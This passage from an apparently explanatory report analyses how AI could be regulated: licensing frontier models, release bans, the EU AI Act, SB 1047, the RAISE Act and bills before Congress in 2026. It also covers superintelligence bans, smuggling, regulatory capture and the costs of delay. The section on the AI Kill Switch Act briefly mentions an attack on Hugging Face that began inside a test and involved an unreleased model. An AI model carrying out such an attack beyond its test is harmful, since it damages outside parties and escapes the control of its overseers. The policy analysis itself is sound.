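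A licence also does more to reduce competitive pressure, because developers can't gain a head start by skipping tests if the agency won't allow the release of untested models. They may still compete to have their models reviewed first, and if they need a licence only for release, they can keep competing internally before release. Bans on particular uses barely affect this competition, since frontier developers sell general-purpose models and their customers choose most of the uses.

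### What legislators have enacted and dropped

The EU's AI Act originally banned eight practices, and those bans have applied since February 2025. The banned practices include building facial recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaking the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

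These bans probably cost frontier developers little, because few made money from the practices on the list. The bans also do not address models that can design a weapon or break into a power grid.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer could not have released such a model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially help to cause a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost at least $500 million. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could then have challenged that judgement in court. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on how people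 would use them, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. A first violation carried a fine of up to $10 million. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban but kept the publication duties. The Act therefore no longer stops a developer from releasing a model that it considers unreasonably dangerous, unless the developer's own framework forbids it.

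Both bans left the word "unreasonable" wide open to argument. Courts routinely apply that standard in accident cases, but they do so after the accident, when they know what happened. A developer deciding whether to release a new kind of model has no earlier cases to go by. A legislator who revived such a ban could make it clearer by naming the tests a model must pass.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability after the veto. OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models in 2023, but CSIS describes a dramatic political shift since then.

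The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, proposed something close to a licence. It would bar advanced AI systems from interstate or foreign commerce until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests. The purposes listed in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) include giving Congress data from real tests, which would also help legislators decide what later rules should contain.

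### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Reuters' account of the talks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

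Three other proposals would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

| Proposal | Power over a model | Who tests | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' bill | Block release, subject to challenge in court | Undecided, possibly government auditors | No published text |
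| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Independent verification organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Block release, order an emergency halt, limit the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revision of a bill from July |
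| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Not a testing law | In a House committee since July |
| Ban on superintelligence | Forbid AI that exceeds human control | Not a testing law | Announced in September |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of these that would require a full licence for each advanced model. Democratic senator Adam Schiff announced it in a news release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a statute could add the published criteria and right of appeal that the current arrangement lacks.

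The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. It also includes an emergency power, which Jacobs said was for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

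The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the inputs to development. CAISI could, for example, cap the yearly increase in training compute, which is much easier to measure than an increase in capability. It could also set a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this power would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem, because most provisions would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it, or in July 2028 if it passed in January 2027.

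The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. In the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to include danger from developing, storing or using a model, so an unreleased model could qualify. Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan's November revision added a category of risk from AI that improves itself. The revision also dropped the July version's limits on new state rules. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

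Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a narrower power. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $55 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take more than a third of its revenue for as long as it refused. That makes a daily penalty a much better deterrent than California's single fine of up to $1 million.

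The bill's triggers are weak, though, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside red-teaming or other structured tests. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the ban as permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban that would last only until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence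 safely and strong public support for doing so.

A regulator enforcing either ban would need to recognise when developers were close to building superintelligence. A developer might sincerely believe that its next model would not be superintelligent and then find that it was. Lawmakers could leave a wide margin by banning training above a chosen amount of compute, but this would also ban many models that were far from superintelligent. A ban on particular methods, such as letting AI systems train their successors without human approval, would be easier to define, but developers might still reach superintelligence by a method it didn't cover.

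Dario Amodei proposed a temporary version of that narrower ban. He asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If a company built a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would let each model help train its successor for only half of that time. Critics quoted by Common Dreams thought his plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances.

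Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth at least $1 billion, charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. Her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

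None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers were enough, Reuters reported. An emergency power that he could present as his own seems more likely to pass than a licensing agency.

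### Three earlier bans

**Italy's block on ChatGPT.** On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

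The drop in output is not a reliable measure of the harm the ban did. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the study with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence on workarounds is more useful, but it concerns users, whereas OpenAI itself obeyed within a day, added privacy notices and an age check, and returned to Italy four weeks later. A regulator that deals with a few large companies should expect them to behave more like OpenAI than like its users.

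**Chip smuggling.** The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Chip smugglers are harder to police than frontier developers. They can divide chips among many small shipments and sell them through intermediaries, who may close one company and open another. A frontier developer can't easily disappear, because it has a known address, customers and thousands of employees. But large companies may also break the rules. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to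 China. Smuggling also matters for a domestic ban on AI development, because it gives foreign rivals the chips to continue.

**Gain-of-function research.** In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later made exceptions for ten, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review of the riskiest proposals.

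The scope of the pause mattered as much as its length. In 2016 NIH officials questioned whether it covered bat coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance was supporting with a federal grant. They accepted the group's argument that it didn't, on condition that the group stop work and report the result if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Experts still disagree about that decision.

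A pause in federal research grants would hardly affect AI developers, because they rely on private money. They would have the same reason as EcoHealth to argue that their work falls outside a definition. A handful of companies could negotiate exceptions directly with officials, so a law should require the agency to publish each exception and its reasons.

### Would a ban push AI development underground?

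The argument that bans drive AI work underground holds only if a developer wants to continue despite the ban, can hide its computing and can keep its staff quiet. According to the hiding rule, a developer is more likely to want to continue when obeying is very burdensome and detection is poor. The hidden work must also create more danger than the ban prevents by stopping other work.

Large training runs are hard to hide physically. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. The chip seller, the electricity company and anyone looking at satellite photographs could notice.

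A data centre's purpose is much easier to hide than the building itself. A company that legally runs 500,000 chips for its customers could set aside 32,000 for a forbidden project, and satellite images would not reveal it. To detect this, a regulator would need records of what the chips were doing.

Physical detection will also get harder. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement in the example would fall to 4,000 chips and less than 6 megawatts in two years. A ban with a fixed compute threshold would gradually become less effective, but lowering the threshold would subject many more companies to the ban.

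Staff who might expose a secret project are a better safeguard, though a limited one. If a project needs 300 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it within a year, the chance that someone does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. But people who share a secret often don't act independently. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Employees kept the secret for years, and outside researchers first found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Nobody outside an AI company could test its unreleased model this way.

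Governments can keep much larger secrets. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Researchers at an American developer can resign and talk to a journalist, so this example is more relevant to whether a treaty could bind states than to a domestic ban.

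A ban may reduce the total danger even if some developers continue in secret. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, or close to 10% in total. If four obey the ban and the fifth continues in secret with a 6% chance, the total falls to 6%. But a ban can increase the danger if the four that obey were already careful. If they had a 0.5% chance each and the fifth had 5%, the total was about 7%. If secrecy raises the fifth developer's chance to 8%, the total rises to 8% even though the other four have stopped.

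The argument is therefore strongest against a broad, long ban on development that only careful companies would obey. It is weak against a rule that blocks the release of one dangerous model, because a company can't secretly sell a product to millions of people. The company would more likely keep using the model internally, which many release bans allow. Extending the ban to internal use, as SB 1047 tried to do, would close this gap, but it would also give the company a real reason to hide its use of the model.

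### Does a ban have to bind everyone?

A related objection is that a ban is pointless unless it binds every developer in the world, because the developers it doesn't bind will take the lead. This objection is serious for a year-long national pause. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models were six to eight months behind the American frontier. If American companies stopped all frontier development for a year and Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the Chinese companies would end the year four to six months ahead.

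However, Chinese companies might not keep up that pace. Some of their progress may depend on American chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to The National, Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and action against distillation. If such measures halved the pace of Chinese developers, a year's pause would at most let them catch up. The smuggling estimates are a reason to doubt that the measures would work that well.

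How widely a ban must apply also depends on its aim. A single developer outside the ban is enough to defeat it if the aim is to prevent superintelligence from ever existing. But a domestic law with a sufficient penalty can stop American companies from releasing untested models even if no other country follows.

A partial ban can also make a race safer by reducing the number of competitors. In the earlier example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where no team knows anyone's capability, cutting the number of teams from five to three would lower the risk of disaster from 60% to 33%. But the model treats the teams as equally willing to take risks. A ban that removed the two most careful teams would lower the risk by less, and might raise it.

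International bans can start with a few countries and grow. In 1987 only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. When some factories in eastern China later broke the ban on one chemical, scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere.

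AI is a harder case on both counts. Manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals with others, while a country that gives up the most capable AI has no obvious substitute. Unlike those chemicals, forbidden training leaves no trace in the air. The treaty's trade rule would be the easiest part for AI negotiators to borrow. They could, for example, agree that advanced chips may be sold only to countries that let inspectors check how companies use them.

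### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Licensing makes capture more tempting for developers because permission to sell is worth more to them than a favourable audit. Established developers can afford the tests and lawyers, and they face less competition while newcomers wait for approval.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Companies have technical knowledge that legislators need, so their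 advice isn't improper in itself. But this draft drew useful criticism only because someone leaked it, which is a good reason to publish such drafts from the start.

Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department creates another risk, since the department also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. An AI licensing agency with its own budget and a fixed term for its director would be better protected from pressure by companies and presidents. Jayapal's plan to have Congress approve each large company would offer less protection, because every approval would invite lobbying.

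A regulator may also depend on companies because it lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposal for compulsory tests would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to apply it. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers. One well-funded agency could know five companies in detail, but its staff would deal repeatedly with the same people.

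### The cost of waiting

Every licensing requirement delays some good models. Customers keep using the old model while they wait, so they lose only the difference in value between the two. If a new model is worth $10 billion a year more to its users than its predecessor, a three-month review costs them $2.5 billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model would cause $500 billion of harm, and the review catches half of such dangers. The review then prevents $2.5 billion of harm on average, which equals the cost of the delay. It would be well worth having if the chance of harm were 3%, and a waste if the agency merely repeated tests that the developer had already done well.

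A financial estimate of the cost of delaying a model's release leaves out benefits that are hard to measure in money. If the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients may die because of the delay. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to delay release anyway, because researchers can still find the treatment later, but a government can't recall a dangerous open-weight model.

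Officials feel the harm from approving a dangerous model more than the harm from delaying a useful one. If a model they approve causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, but the people who would have gained from a model that was six months late will rarely know what they missed. Without outside pressure, an agency may therefore become too cautious. Officials who answer to a president who strongly wants fast AI growth may instead feel pressure to approve models too readily. Congress could limit both problems by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each decision, what the review found and how long it took.
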